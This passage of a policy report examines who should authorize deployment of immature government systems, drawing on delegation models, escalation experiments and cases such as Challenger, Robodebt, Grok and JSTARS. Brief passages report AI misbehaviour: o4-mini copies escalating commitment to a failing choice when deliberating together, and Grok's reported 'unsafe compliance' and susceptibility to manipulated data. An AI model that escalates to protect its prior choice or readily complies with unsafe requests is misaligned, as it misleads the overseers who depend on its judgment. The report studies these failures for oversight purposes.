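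Letting the sponsor decide when the loss is really 90 is a bigger mistake (8), though, than letting the scientists decide when it is really 10 (1.6). Someone who thinks the three losses in the table are equally likely should prefer the scientists to the sponsor, and the person in the middle to both.

These figures depend on the mix of projects, and good early screening makes an overconfident sponsor less dangerous. For example, if earlier reviews had removed every project with p above 0.3, the sponsor and the scientists would do equally well when the true loss is 40.

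### Formal and real authority

This report has so far assumed that everybody knows p, but a commander usually doesn't. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a subordinate's proposal will usually approve it, because choosing alone might turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority.

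When superiors are overworked or a decision is urgent, they have less time to investigate, so real authority shifts to their subordinates. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models probably has this effect. A commander with a month to decide and few evaluators will rely on whoever prepared the recommendation and on the vendor's own benchmarks. A policy meant to put the sponsor in charge could therefore give much of the control to the company.

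Superiors can take back control by learning more, but their subordinates may then learn less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, both sides work to find out which option is best, and subordinates make less effort when they expect to be overruled. As an invented example, suppose a commander has a 30 percent chance of working out alone which version of the vehicle model to use. The engineers have an 80 percent chance of finding the version they prefer, which gives the commander, on average, 60 percent of the value of the best one.

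A commander who keeps the decision gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 64 percent of the possible value. Letting the engineers decide yields 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54 percent. But if the engineers lose interest when somebody else decides, and their chance of success falls from 80 to 50 percent, the commander who keeps the decision gets 51 percent.

Supervision discourages people when their job is to discover something nobody knows yet, such as which weather makes the model fail. But closer checks improve behavior when everybody knows in advance what misconduct looks like, such as faking a test result. A sponsor can therefore audit test records strictly without second-guessing every engineering judgment.

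The party with the most at stake isn't always the best one to decide. Deimen (2023) models an organization with two divisions, one of which matters more to headquarters. Headquarters sometimes does best by letting the less important division decide, because that division is better informed.

### Advice from people who expect to be overruled

A sponsor who keeps the decision and asks the scientists for their estimate may not get an honest answer. Suppose the scientists think p is 0.3 and would hold the system back, but they know that the sponsor deploys anything below 0.5. They have a reason to report 0.6, because the sponsor would deploy the system if they reported 0.3. A sponsor who expects this will discount what they say, and the scientists will be unable to prove they are sincere when they do think p is 0.6. The sponsor therefore still knows less than the scientists do after asking them.

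Experts may also withhold information, even where nobody punishes dissent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can share early information that makes it easier for the superior to investigate. If their interests differ enough, the subordinate withholds it, because a well-informed superior overrules subordinates more often. An engineer who wants another month to work on the vehicle model might not mention encouraging results from dry weather, fearing that the commander would deploy the model at once.

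*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares asking a biased expert for advice with letting the expert decide. The superior does better by letting the expert decide, unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the superior's own uncertainty. This is because an expert who only advises has a reason to blur the facts, whereas one who decides will use everything they know, even though their bias makes the choice somewhat wrong. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme, and that letting an intermediary decide is sometimes best.

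That result applies to choices of degree, such as how many units should get the vehicle model. Yes-or-no decisions work differently, according to *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014). If the superior has no information of their own and the expert's bias is small, asking for a recommendation gives the same result as delegating. If the bias is large enough that the superior ignores the advice, delegating would be worse.

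Their expert leans toward approval, but the same reasoning applies to a cautious one. Suppose the sponsor knows nothing about p, and the scientists, who approve only below 0.1, say no. The sponsor can infer only that p lies between 0.1 and 1, with an average of 0.55. A sponsor with a cutoff of 0.5 will follow that advice. A sponsor who counts the loss as 8 instead of 10 has a cutoff of about 0.56 and will deploy anyway. The scientists reject nine projects in ten, so their refusal contains little information, and a small change in how the sponsor weighs the loss is enough to make it worthless.

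Garfagnini and colleagues also find that when the superior has some information too, asking the expert for advice works better than requiring both to vote yes. The expert knows that a yes vote counts only if the superior also approves, and so votes yes less cautiously. Something similar could happen when a program manager and a safety engineer must both sign off, with each relying on the other to catch mistakes.

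In all these results, success means meeting the superior's own goals, so they offer only limited support for sponsor control. If a commander undercounts harm to civilians, an arrangement that serves the commander well may still harm them. It may make more sense to treat Congress or the public as the superior, and the commander and the scientists as two experts who lean in opposite directions. Requiring an independent official's concurrence would then let Congress limit a sponsor whose estimate of the loss differs from its own.

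### Who has to prove the case

Because there is little evidence about an immature system, the burden of proof often matters more than who decides. Suppose senior officials set the cutoff for p at 0.2, and the tests show only that p is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.6. The system waits if the project has to prove that p is below 0.2, but it goes into use on the same evidence if objectors have to prove that p is above 0.2. Managers reversed the burden of proof in this way before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when they wanted proof that it was unsafe to fly.

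The formula gives a rough guide to who should bear the burden of proof. With no evidence, and p equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, deploying is worth 5 − L/2, which is zero if the loss is 10 and −15 if it is 40. So the project should have to prove its case when a failure would do more harm than a success would do good, while a tool that summarizes meetings can reasonably go ahead until somebody shows a problem.

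The burden of proof also affects who collects evidence. A program manager who has to show that the vehicle model works in rain will pay for flights in the rain. A manager who can proceed until somebody shows that it doesn't work has a reason not to test it. Objectors rarely have the aircraft or the budget to run the test.

An adviser's usual leaning also matters. In the model of Garfagnini and colleagues, a superior already inclined to approve always takes an enthusiast's rejection seriously, because an enthusiast rejects only when the signs are bad. A developer's warning that its own product isn't ready, which may cost it a sale, therefore deserves more weight than the same warning from someone who objects to most projects, and its assurance that the product is ready deserves less.

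### Do people keep backing their own projects?

People who started a project may also want to continue it to avoid admitting a mistake. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested it on 240 business students, who played executives at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of invented results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions.

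Among students who had made the first choice themselves, those who got bad news put more money into that division than those who got good news. The finding became famous, but later attempts to reproduce it had mixed results.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, gave 365 students Staw's materials but changed the subject to advertising or product design. All the students had made the first choice. Across seven comparisons, bad news made almost no difference. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave 365 Polish speakers a translation of Staw's own scenario. The participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice.

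Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, and published their plan before analyzing the answers of 400 adults recruited online. Responsibility mattered. After bad news, people who had made the first choice gave the chosen division $8.4 million on average, compared with $7.0 million from people who had inherited the choice, but both groups gave it less than half the money. The table covers only people who had made the first choice.

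| Study | Share reinvested after bad news | Share reinvested after good news |
|---|---|---|
| Staw | 65% | 46% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, average of seven comparisons | 54% | 55% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

The experiments suggest that people are somewhat more committed to their own choices than to a predecessor's, but most still respond sensibly to bad news. The effect of having made the original choice is uncertain, because Dhanda and colleagues didn't find it when they repeated another experiment, from 2007.

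The evidence that money already spent affects decisions looks stronger. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combines 20 experiments and finds that past spending has a large effect on people's willingness to continue a project, especially in information technology. This effect is distinct from that of responsibility. A newcomer can also be reluctant to waste what a predecessor spent, so replacing the program manager might not remove it.

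These experiments differ from a government AI project, since the volunteers had no career at stake and spent perhaps half an hour on the task. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students never had enough information to know which division deserved the money, so nobody could show that those who persisted were wrong. Evidence from large real projects, such as Denver's airport and the Shoreham nuclear plant, comes mostly from case studies. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites several of them. Researchers tend to pick such cases because they went badly, so a project that someone rescued by persisting is less likely to be studied.

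Support for the proposed remedies is also uneven. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a functioning organization and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Another remedy is to judge managers on how they reach decisions instead of on results. A 2021 attempt to reproduce its benefits failed, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a page in a database of replications.

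The Pentagon's 2025 reform moves away from separating the two decisions by keeping the executives responsible for programs in their posts longer. These executives should learn more about their systems, but they will also judge their own earlier choices more often. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. An outside review after a bad test would keep most of the benefit of long service and let someone less attached to the program also assess whether to continue.

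If officials give that review to an AI model, it would be unwise to assume that the model is impartial without testing it in the arrangement in which it will work. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's task on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Acting alone, the model put only 23 percent of the money into its own earlier choice after bad news, less than any of the human groups did. When two copies deliberated as equals, 99 percent of the trials ended in escalation, compared with 46 percent when one copy decided and the other advised. In another version, the prompt told the model to play an executive whose reputation and stock options depended on the failing division, and the model gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. The model is old by now, and the last result may partly reflect the instruction to play that role.

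### Evidence that would settle the question

A record of who predicted failures correctly would be the most useful evidence for government AI projects, but nobody appears to have published one. Before each deployment, the sponsor, the program manager, the developer and the testers could each write down the probability that the system will fail a stated standard within six months. An office with no part in the project would keep the forecasts sealed and compare them with what happened.

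A record of forecasts and outcomes could become informative fairly quickly. Suppose the sponsor puts the risk of failure at 10 percent for each of 20 similar systems, and the testers put it at 30 percent. Five or more failures would occur about 4 times in 100 if the sponsor is right, and about 76 times in 100 if the testers are right. Scoring the forecasts would also discourage exaggeration, because scientists who always reported a 60 percent risk would soon have a poor record.

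A decision to hold a system back is hard to judge because nobody sees whether the system would have failed. Shadow tests, in which the system runs but nobody acts on its output, would provide some of that evidence. For low-risk tools, a department could also assign projects at random, letting the sponsor decide alone on some and requiring a tester's agreement on others, and then compare failures, delays and benefits. Random assignment would be much harder to justify for weapons.

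Auditors could study escalation by comparing projects with equally bad test results, some still led by the official who started them and others passed to a successor for unrelated reasons. If the original officials continued their projects more often, and their systems later did worse, that would be good evidence for giving the decision to someone else.

Forecasts can show who estimates p well, but not how much a failure matters. That supports NASA's practice of having senior officials set the acceptable risk in advance, with the best forecasters then estimating whether a system is within it. In the example with a true loss of 40, a cutoff of 0.2 and honest estimates of p give the best possible result. Scientists who thought the cutoff too lax could still inflate their estimates, and a sponsor could press them for lower ones, so somebody would have to keep comparing the forecasts with the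 results.

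## What happened when sponsors overruled safety objections

Without a published record of forecasts and outcomes, the best evidence about overruled objections comes from inquiries into single projects. The most thorough inquiries examined the space shuttle Challenger, the HealthCare.gov website, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which collected debts using simple division. None of these was an AI system, and neither was JSTARS, a radar aircraft that went to war years before it was finished. In all four cases, people argued about whether to go ahead with something that others thought unready or unsound, and they left testimony or documents about how the argument ended. The public record on Grok, the only AI system discussed here, is much thinner.

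### Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that NASA expected it to be about 26°F at launch the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. The engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rings and make them seal too slowly to hold back hot gas.

The engineers' main evidence came from a launch a year earlier, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas had leaked past the first ring in a joint and left jet-black grease behind it. But gas had also leaked, though less of it, on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he couldn't quantify the danger. He had been trying since October to get data on how the rings behaved in the cold.

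In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning and objected to adding a new launch rule the night before a flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the company's objection. Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its advice.

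Morton Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation, and the company faxed NASA a signed rationale for launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

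Lund later explained that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready. That night the burden of proof shifted, and he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, which they couldn't do. They had learned almost nothing new during the break.

Officials above Mulloy had the authority to launch. The commission's chairman asked four of them whether they had known of Thiokol's objection, and none had. Mulloy had telephoned one of the four, the shuttle program manager, at about 11:30 that night about the booster recovery ships. He didn't mention the O-rings because he thought managers at his level had settled the matter. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known of the objection.

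In the morning, an ice team measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster. The team didn't report it, because the launch rules set no limit on surface temperature. A joint in the lower part of that booster failed, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA already had something close to a concurrence rule that night, since Hardy wouldn't proceed without the contractor's agreement. It failed because Thiokol needed NASA's business. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

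### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov opened on October 1, 2013, to sell health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. CMS, the agency responsible for the site, needed a signed authorization to operate before launch. On September 20, CMS's chief information security officer, Teresa Fryer, recommended denying it, according to the House Oversight Committee. She cited high security risks and problems with testing, including the system's availability.

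CMS technology officials would normally have signed the security authorization for HealthCare.gov, but they balked because testing was incomplete, so the agency's head, Marilyn Tavenner, signed it instead (Medical Xpress, 2015). The temporary authorization was dated September 27. A memo obtained by the Associated Press warned of a potentially high risk and called for six months of monitoring and further tests, according to ThinkAdvisor's *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013). The memo attributed the unfinished security assessment to "systems readiness issues" (Vote Smart, 2014).

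Fryer drafted and signed a page acknowledging the level of risk, but she told the House Oversight Committee that her signature didn't mean she agreed with the decision. She also wrote a memo. According to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov Is Secure, Says CMS Official Who Voiced Early Concerns* (2014), she didn't send it because new protections had reassured her somewhat and the decision now belonged to Tavenner.

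The site had a troubled opening, but no security disaster followed. Testers finished a full assessment on December 18, after the agency had fixed several high-risk problems. In January, Fryer told Congress that there had been no successful attacks and that she would now recommend a new authorization, according to ABC News' *Passes Critical Security Tests* (2014). GAO later found remaining weaknesses and made six recommendations in *Healthcare.gov*.

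Politics affected what the public heard. Roll Call's *Issa’s Quest Continues to Expose HealthCare.gov Security Gaps* (2013) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Darrell Issa, first released selected portions of Fryer's interview. The public therefore learned of her objection weeks before she testified that the site had become safer.

Three and a half months without a successful attack doesn't prove that Tavenner was right. Even if the chance of a serious breach in that time had been 20 percent, there would most likely have been none. But others could check how she made the decision, because a senior official signed, the risk was described in the file, and the permission had conditions and an end date. The weakest part was the timing, since CMS had only 11 days between Fryer's recommendation and the launch, too few to finish the tests.

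### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. Its computers took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

For instance, suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job, and then truthfully reports no income while on benefits for the rest of the year. The system spreads those earnings evenly over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department then demands money back unless the person can show otherwise. As with Challenger, the burden of proof was on the people who had less power and often lacked the records.

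In November 2014, before the scheme existed, the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, received legal advice that this averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ. The next February, Human Services sent a proposal to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. In it, Human Services recognized that averaging would need a change in the law, and projected 866,857 checks on recipients and savings of about A$1 billion. Morrison authorized both departments to develop the proposal further.

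A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 as one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), drawing on the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recounts that the paper the committee considered mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry. Social Services eventually gave him the 2014 advice, but added new advice defending averaging and said the scheme had changed since 2014. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The Royal Commission later found that the new advice was wrong and that the department's claim about changes to the scheme was false.

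The scheme continued for another two and a half years. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging were unlawful, and in November the government said it would stop raising debts from averages alone. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 it settled with victims for A$1.2 billion, more than officials had expected the scheme to save.

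Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt Royal Commission, wrote that officials went to great lengths to please ministers "on a quest for savings" (preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). She also found that the departments' in-house lawyers were "compromised" (Neilson, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, 2023).

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were helping to prepare the Cabinet paper, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission didn't refer anyone for prosecution because it didn't have enough evidence that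 would be admissible in a criminal court.

Robodebt partly involved concealment, so it is a poor guide to honest disagreements. It also shows that an independent reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion when the agency under review chooses which documents the reviewer sees. The Ombudsman needed the original legal advice and the instructions behind it, rather than the department's account of them.

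### Grok on classified networks

In February 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified systems for all lawful purposes. News' *Pentagon, Musk's xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) attributes this to a defense official who spoke to Axios. The report came the day before Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, when Claude was still the only model on those systems. Whether or not Grok was ready, a second supplier would have strengthened the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic.

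Four days later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) described warnings from several parts of the government, including the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, and the National Security Agency (NSA). Most of the account relies on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis | Reply |
|---|---|---|
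| A GSA team warned senior officials about Grok's safety | Unnamed people, plus a quotation from the team's report | A GSA official said the agency tests models rigorously and had followed its procedures |
| An NSA review in November 2024 found security concerns particular to Grok | Unnamed people describing a classified document | None quoted |
| The Pentagon's responsible AI team sent memos about Grok up the chain of command | Unnamed people | A spokesman said the department was excited to work with xAI and would deploy Grok soon |
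| The head of that team, Matthew Johnson, resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought | His departure is public; unnamed people gave the reason | Johnson pointed to a post praising his team |
| Grok is unusually vulnerable to manipulated data | Unnamed people who had reviewed it | Musk and xAI didn't respond |

The quotation from the GSA report is the strongest evidence of a written objection. It attributes Grok's failures to "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that the model too readily did what users asked when it had no added filters. That is a serious fault in a public chatbot. It might matter less in a military system if the Pentagon had added its own filters, or more if an intruder could give the model instructions.

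The NSA's review was 15 months old by the time of the agreement. Companies replace their models several times in such a period, so the review may have been out of date, though the same weaknesses may have persisted. Neither agency is known to have had the power to block the Pentagon's decision, and the name of whoever accepted the risk isn't public.

In a later letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok at all and what it had done about the agencies' concerns, and set a deadline of March 30 for a reply. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* condemned the decision. Both relied on the newspaper's report for the agencies' warnings, so neither independently confirms that report.

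The Pentagon has since used Grok in war. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, declared under oath that the government version of Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Stanley made the statement to help defend an xAI data center against a pollution lawsuit, so he had reason to stress the model's usefulness. The published extract gives no error rate and doesn't separate Grok's contribution from that of other software. In September the Pentagon offered Grok for Government to military users more widely, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*.

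None of this shows whether the people who warned about Grok were right. The Pentagon may have tested the model thoroughly and fixed the faults, or it may have ignored them and been lucky so far. The Pentagon could largely settle this question by giving Congress the test results for the version it put on classified networks.

### JSTARS in the Gulf War

Sponsors sometimes benefit from using a system before it is finished. The Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System, or JSTARS, was a radar on a converted Boeing 707 that could track vehicles far behind enemy lines. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the program had two prototype aircraft and years of development ahead.

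In September 1990, Air Force representatives argued that JSTARS wasn't ready, and General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the region, decided not to request it, according to Stewart's *JSTARS Arrives in Saudi Arabia (12 JAN 1991)*. His intelligence chief, Jack Leide, raised the matter again after running into him at an officers' club, arguing that no other system could see far enough into Iraqi-held territory to show how Iraq's best troops would respond to a ground attack.

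Senior officers who had watched a successful trial in Europe also spoke up for JSTARS. In mid-December a joint Army and Air Force team briefed Schwarzkopf on the system's strengths and weaknesses, and on December 17 he ordered it to be working by January 15. This broke with policy because the Army had no procedure for taking an unfinished system to war (Tagg, 2015, *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm*).

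*Joint STARS Does Its Stuff* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reports that the services trained 70 operators in only about three weeks, including some privates taken out of basic training, and that engineers from the manufacturer were on every flight. The Army officer in charge of the Joint STARS ground stations admitted that they "had no idea what we were looking at" on the first mission.

JSTARS then flew every night of the war. When Iraqi troops attacked the Saudi town of Khafji, its crews could tell commanders that no reinforcements were following. On another night they found a formation of 60 vehicles, and aircraft reportedly destroyed 58 tanks.

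The most critical account is *The Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System* by Samborowski (1992), an Army officer who deployed with the system. He reports that operators sometimes lost three hours of a ten-and-a-half-hour flight to faults. They could rarely watch the battlefield and develop targets at the same time, mainly because the technology was immature. As precautions, they flew trial missions before the fighting began, and operators in the air and on the ground checked targets with each other before a strike to avoid hitting their own side.

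The Air Force was right that JSTARS wasn't finished, but Schwarzkopf was probably still right to use it because he had nothing else that did the same job. He also knew roughly what was wrong with it, and a crew notices at once when its radar stops working, unlike an analyst whose AI model misses a truck.

The conditions were also unusually favorable. Iraqi armor moved in large columns across open desert with few civilians nearby, and coalition aircraft controlled the sky. JSTARS had a harder time in the mountains of Bosnia a few years later. GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1997) called the decision to begin full production premature and risky. The Gulf deployment also set back the program's own testing, which General Ronald Fogleman described as "very disruptive" in Aviation Week's *LESS DISRUPTIVE*. Success in the Gulf was therefore weak evidence of how JSTARS would perform in another war,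 and the disrupted tests would have provided better evidence.

### Do the same failures recur?

People who write about such cases often blame three failures: objections get weaker as they move up the hierarchy, officials set the date before they know whether the system works, and nobody records why officials went ahead.

| Case | Did the objection reach the person with authority? | Did a date come first? | Written reason for going ahead |
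|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | No | Yes, though NASA had just postponed for wind | Yes, in the contractor's fax |
| HealthCare.gov | The risk did; Fryer's own memo didn't | Yes | Yes, with conditions |
| Robodebt | The minister's paper raised the legal problem; the Cabinet committee's didn't | Yes, the budget timetable | None known for rejecting the 2014 advice |
| Grok | Unknown | Possibly | None published |
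| JSTARS | Yes, in person | Yes, the approaching war | None known from the time |

Schwarzkopf also had a deadline, so having one doesn't distinguish the bad outcomes from the good ones. NASA's deadline was also less rigid than people tend to remember. NASA had called off the previous day's launch because of high winds, so managers could delay for a danger they accepted as real. The launch rules had no temperature limit for the O-rings. If engineers had agreed on one months earlier, the cold would probably have stopped the launch without an argument. This is another reason to set the acceptable risk in advance, as NASA now does.

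Thiokol faxed NASA a written reason for launching Challenger, but this did not prevent the disaster. William Lucas, who ran the NASA center responsible for the boosters, saw the fax before the launch. It gave him the managers' conclusion without showing how strongly the company's engineers disagreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of them opposed the flight. Fryer's page from the HealthCare.gov project was more useful because she had drafted it herself. A written reason for an override should include the objection in the objector's own words.

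The outcomes best match whether objections reached the people with final authority. In the two disasters they did not, while Tavenner and Schwarzkopf knew in general terms what was wrong. Objections can also start to weaken long before the final decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had been minimizing the joint problem in briefings to managers as the problem got worse.

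But four cases can't establish much. If objections had been lost in two of the four for reasons unrelated to the outcome, those two would still be the two disasters one time in six. A chance match is even more likely when there are three possible failures to choose from.

In the successful cases, people also kept looking for faults after the system was in use. CMS went on testing its website, and JSTARS crews revised their procedures after each mission. Nobody could correct a fault in Challenger once the boosters had ignited. Robodebt could have been stopped at any time, but officials misled the person investigating it.

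### The overrides that nobody counts

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they give a distorted picture of how overrides turn out. Suppose governments override 200 safety objections, and 10 of the overrides end in serious harm. If investigators study 9 of those 10 cases but only 2 of the other 190, then 9 of the 11 published cases will involve serious harm, although the true rate is 1 in 20.

Investigators who study only the harmful cases can also mistake a common condition for a cause. If 8 of the 9 harmful cases had a tight deadline, but so did 170 of the 190 harmless ones, the proportion is about the same in both groups, and a tight deadline doesn't help predict harm.

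Successes can also mislead. In 1985, after O-ring damage on an earlier flight, NASA put a formal constraint on shuttle launches. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and his superiors didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. All six flights returned safely. Anyone who judged the waivers by their results would have approved of them until Challenger was lost on January 28, 1986. Even if each flight had had a one in ten chance of disaster, six safe flights in a row would have been more likely than not.

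Some successes also get plenty of attention. Most public information about JSTARS comes from the Army's historians, people who worked on the program and a magazine close to the Air Force, all of whom had reason to describe it favorably. Dull cases are the most likely to go unreported, such as a tool that a sponsor deployed over an objection and that proved slightly disappointing.

Objections that succeed are even harder to assess. If Schwarzkopf had stuck to his first decision, nobody would have known what JSTARS could have seen at Khafji, and the Air Force's objection would have looked like ordinary caution.

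A register of objections would correct much of this, provided that officials filled in each entry before they knew the outcome. NASA's centers already keep lists of formal dissents and what happened to them. A fuller register would record:

- the objection in the objector's own words, including what failure they expected and how soon
- the evidence on each side, and which tests were missing
- who decided, whether that person had read the objection, and why they accepted or rejected it
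- any conditions on use, and a date for looking at the decision again

An office outside the project would later add to the register whether the predicted failure happened, what other harm occurred and what good the system did. The register would have to include objections that stopped a project, along with a comparison group of deployments that nobody objected to. Agencies could withhold classified details and still publish the totals. The register should also list waivers, because a senior official who saw the six O-ring waivers together might have been alarmed.

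Useful results would take time. If serious failures followed 15 percent of overrides and 5 percent of other deployments, the office would need records of about 140 overrides and 140 other deployments to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One agency may not override that many objections in a decade, so agencies would have to use the same form and combine their entries.

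## Does independent testing delay useful systems, and what does skipping it cost?

The Pentagon has recorded the cost and schedule of its weapons programs for decades, and auditors and testers have used those records to argue about whether tests are worth the time. People who want faster deployment say tests keep useful systems from the soldiers and officials who need them. Defenders of testing say it finds faults that would cost more to repair once a system is in production or in use. Both can be right about the same test, since it can delay a system by six months and still prevent something worse.

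### What delayed 115 weapons programs

In *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), examined 115 programs with delays ranging from six months to 15 years. It started with the 320 programs on its oversight list and left out those less than six months late, those that had reached full production by 2000, and a few classified ones. Most programs had several causes of delay, so they appear more than once in the table.

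| Cause of delay | Programs | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found during tests | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in running the tests | 26 | 23% |

Problems in running a test were never the only cause of a delay. The Navy had 16 of the 26 cases, many of which occurred because a ship or a practice target wasn't available. DOT&E's director concluded in the office's *FY 2014 Annual Report* that "fixing the deficiencies causes delays, not the testing".

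DOT&E was judging itself, and Inside Defense noted that the study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The categories also favored the office. A test that takes the full year planned for it causes no delay by this method, even if three months would have been enough. If a radio failed a requirement that no soldier cared about, the study would presumably count that as a fault in the radio. Because the sample contains only late programs, it can't show whether programs with less testing finish sooner.

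The director's summary also makes the statistics sound stronger than they are. The office estimated how strongly each cause was associated with longer delays, and reported p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least that strong if there were none, so a lower one is better evidence. The p-value was 0.001 for manufacturing and software problems, and 0.11 for faults found in operational tests, just above the office's rough cutoff of 0.10. It was above 0.30 for faults found in developmental tests and for problems in running tests, but only 26 programs had problems in running tests, so the office could easily have missed a moderate effect of those problems.

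An earlier review is more persuasive about what caused delays because the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, commissioned it. His job was to get weapons delivered, so he had little reason to protect the testers. According to ExecutiveGov, the review covered 40 programs with significant delays and found that testing contributed to the delay in seven but wasn't a principal cause in any. Carter and the test director both signed the resulting memo, Military Periscope (2011) reported.

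To find the programs most likely to have a grievance, GAO asked the military services in 2015 which ones had had significant disputes with the test office, then studied ten of the 42 they named. POGO's *Congressional watchdog confirms weapon testing benefits* (2015) reports that a main cause of tension was the test office's discovery that a contract's requirements had little to do with success in combat. The office then asked for harder tests, which program managers and contractors resisted. GAO found that the extra costs can come from the added tests, production delays, and refitting systems already built. So testing itself sometimes adds delay and expense, although refitting would cost less if the test came earlier.

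### Proving the technology first

GAO has also compared programs that proved their technology and design early with programs that didn't. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) describes an exploratory analysis of 17 programs, up from 15 the year before. Costs and schedules grew significantly less in programs that had followed at least one of three practices:

- showing, before development began, that every critical technology worked in a relevant environment and in nearly final form
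- completing a preliminary design review before development began
- releasing at least 90 percent of the design drawings by the critical design review, a later check

In GAO's 2020 figures, schedules grew by 10.3 percent among programs that followed one of the practices it examined, and by 50.3 percent among those that didn't. Defense One (2022) cites GAO figures in which programs with an early design review had 36 percent less cost growth and 31 percent less schedule growth.

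Seventeen programs is a small sample, and nobody assigned the practices at random. A simple truck is easier to prove early than a new kind of missile, and would probably run into less trouble anyway. GAO described the relationship as a correlation in its 2022 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. "Growth" is also measured against a program's own estimate. A team that spends three years proving its technology before development starts can make a better estimate, and those three years may not count as part of the schedule. Such programs are more predictable, but they may not get systems to the troops any sooner.

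A program's own engineers can also carry out most of these practices. GAO's comparison therefore supports finding out early whether a technology works, but it gives little evidence about whether an outside tester should have to approve the result.

More recent figures show that skipping the early proof doesn't reliably save time. Projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route are supposed to finish within five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Seven of eight programs now on the route still had immature technologies, and some programs have ended without producing anything the military could field. Independent tests probably aren't the main reason for these problems, because the test office oversees few projects on this route, though those few may include some of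 the largest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that programs start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

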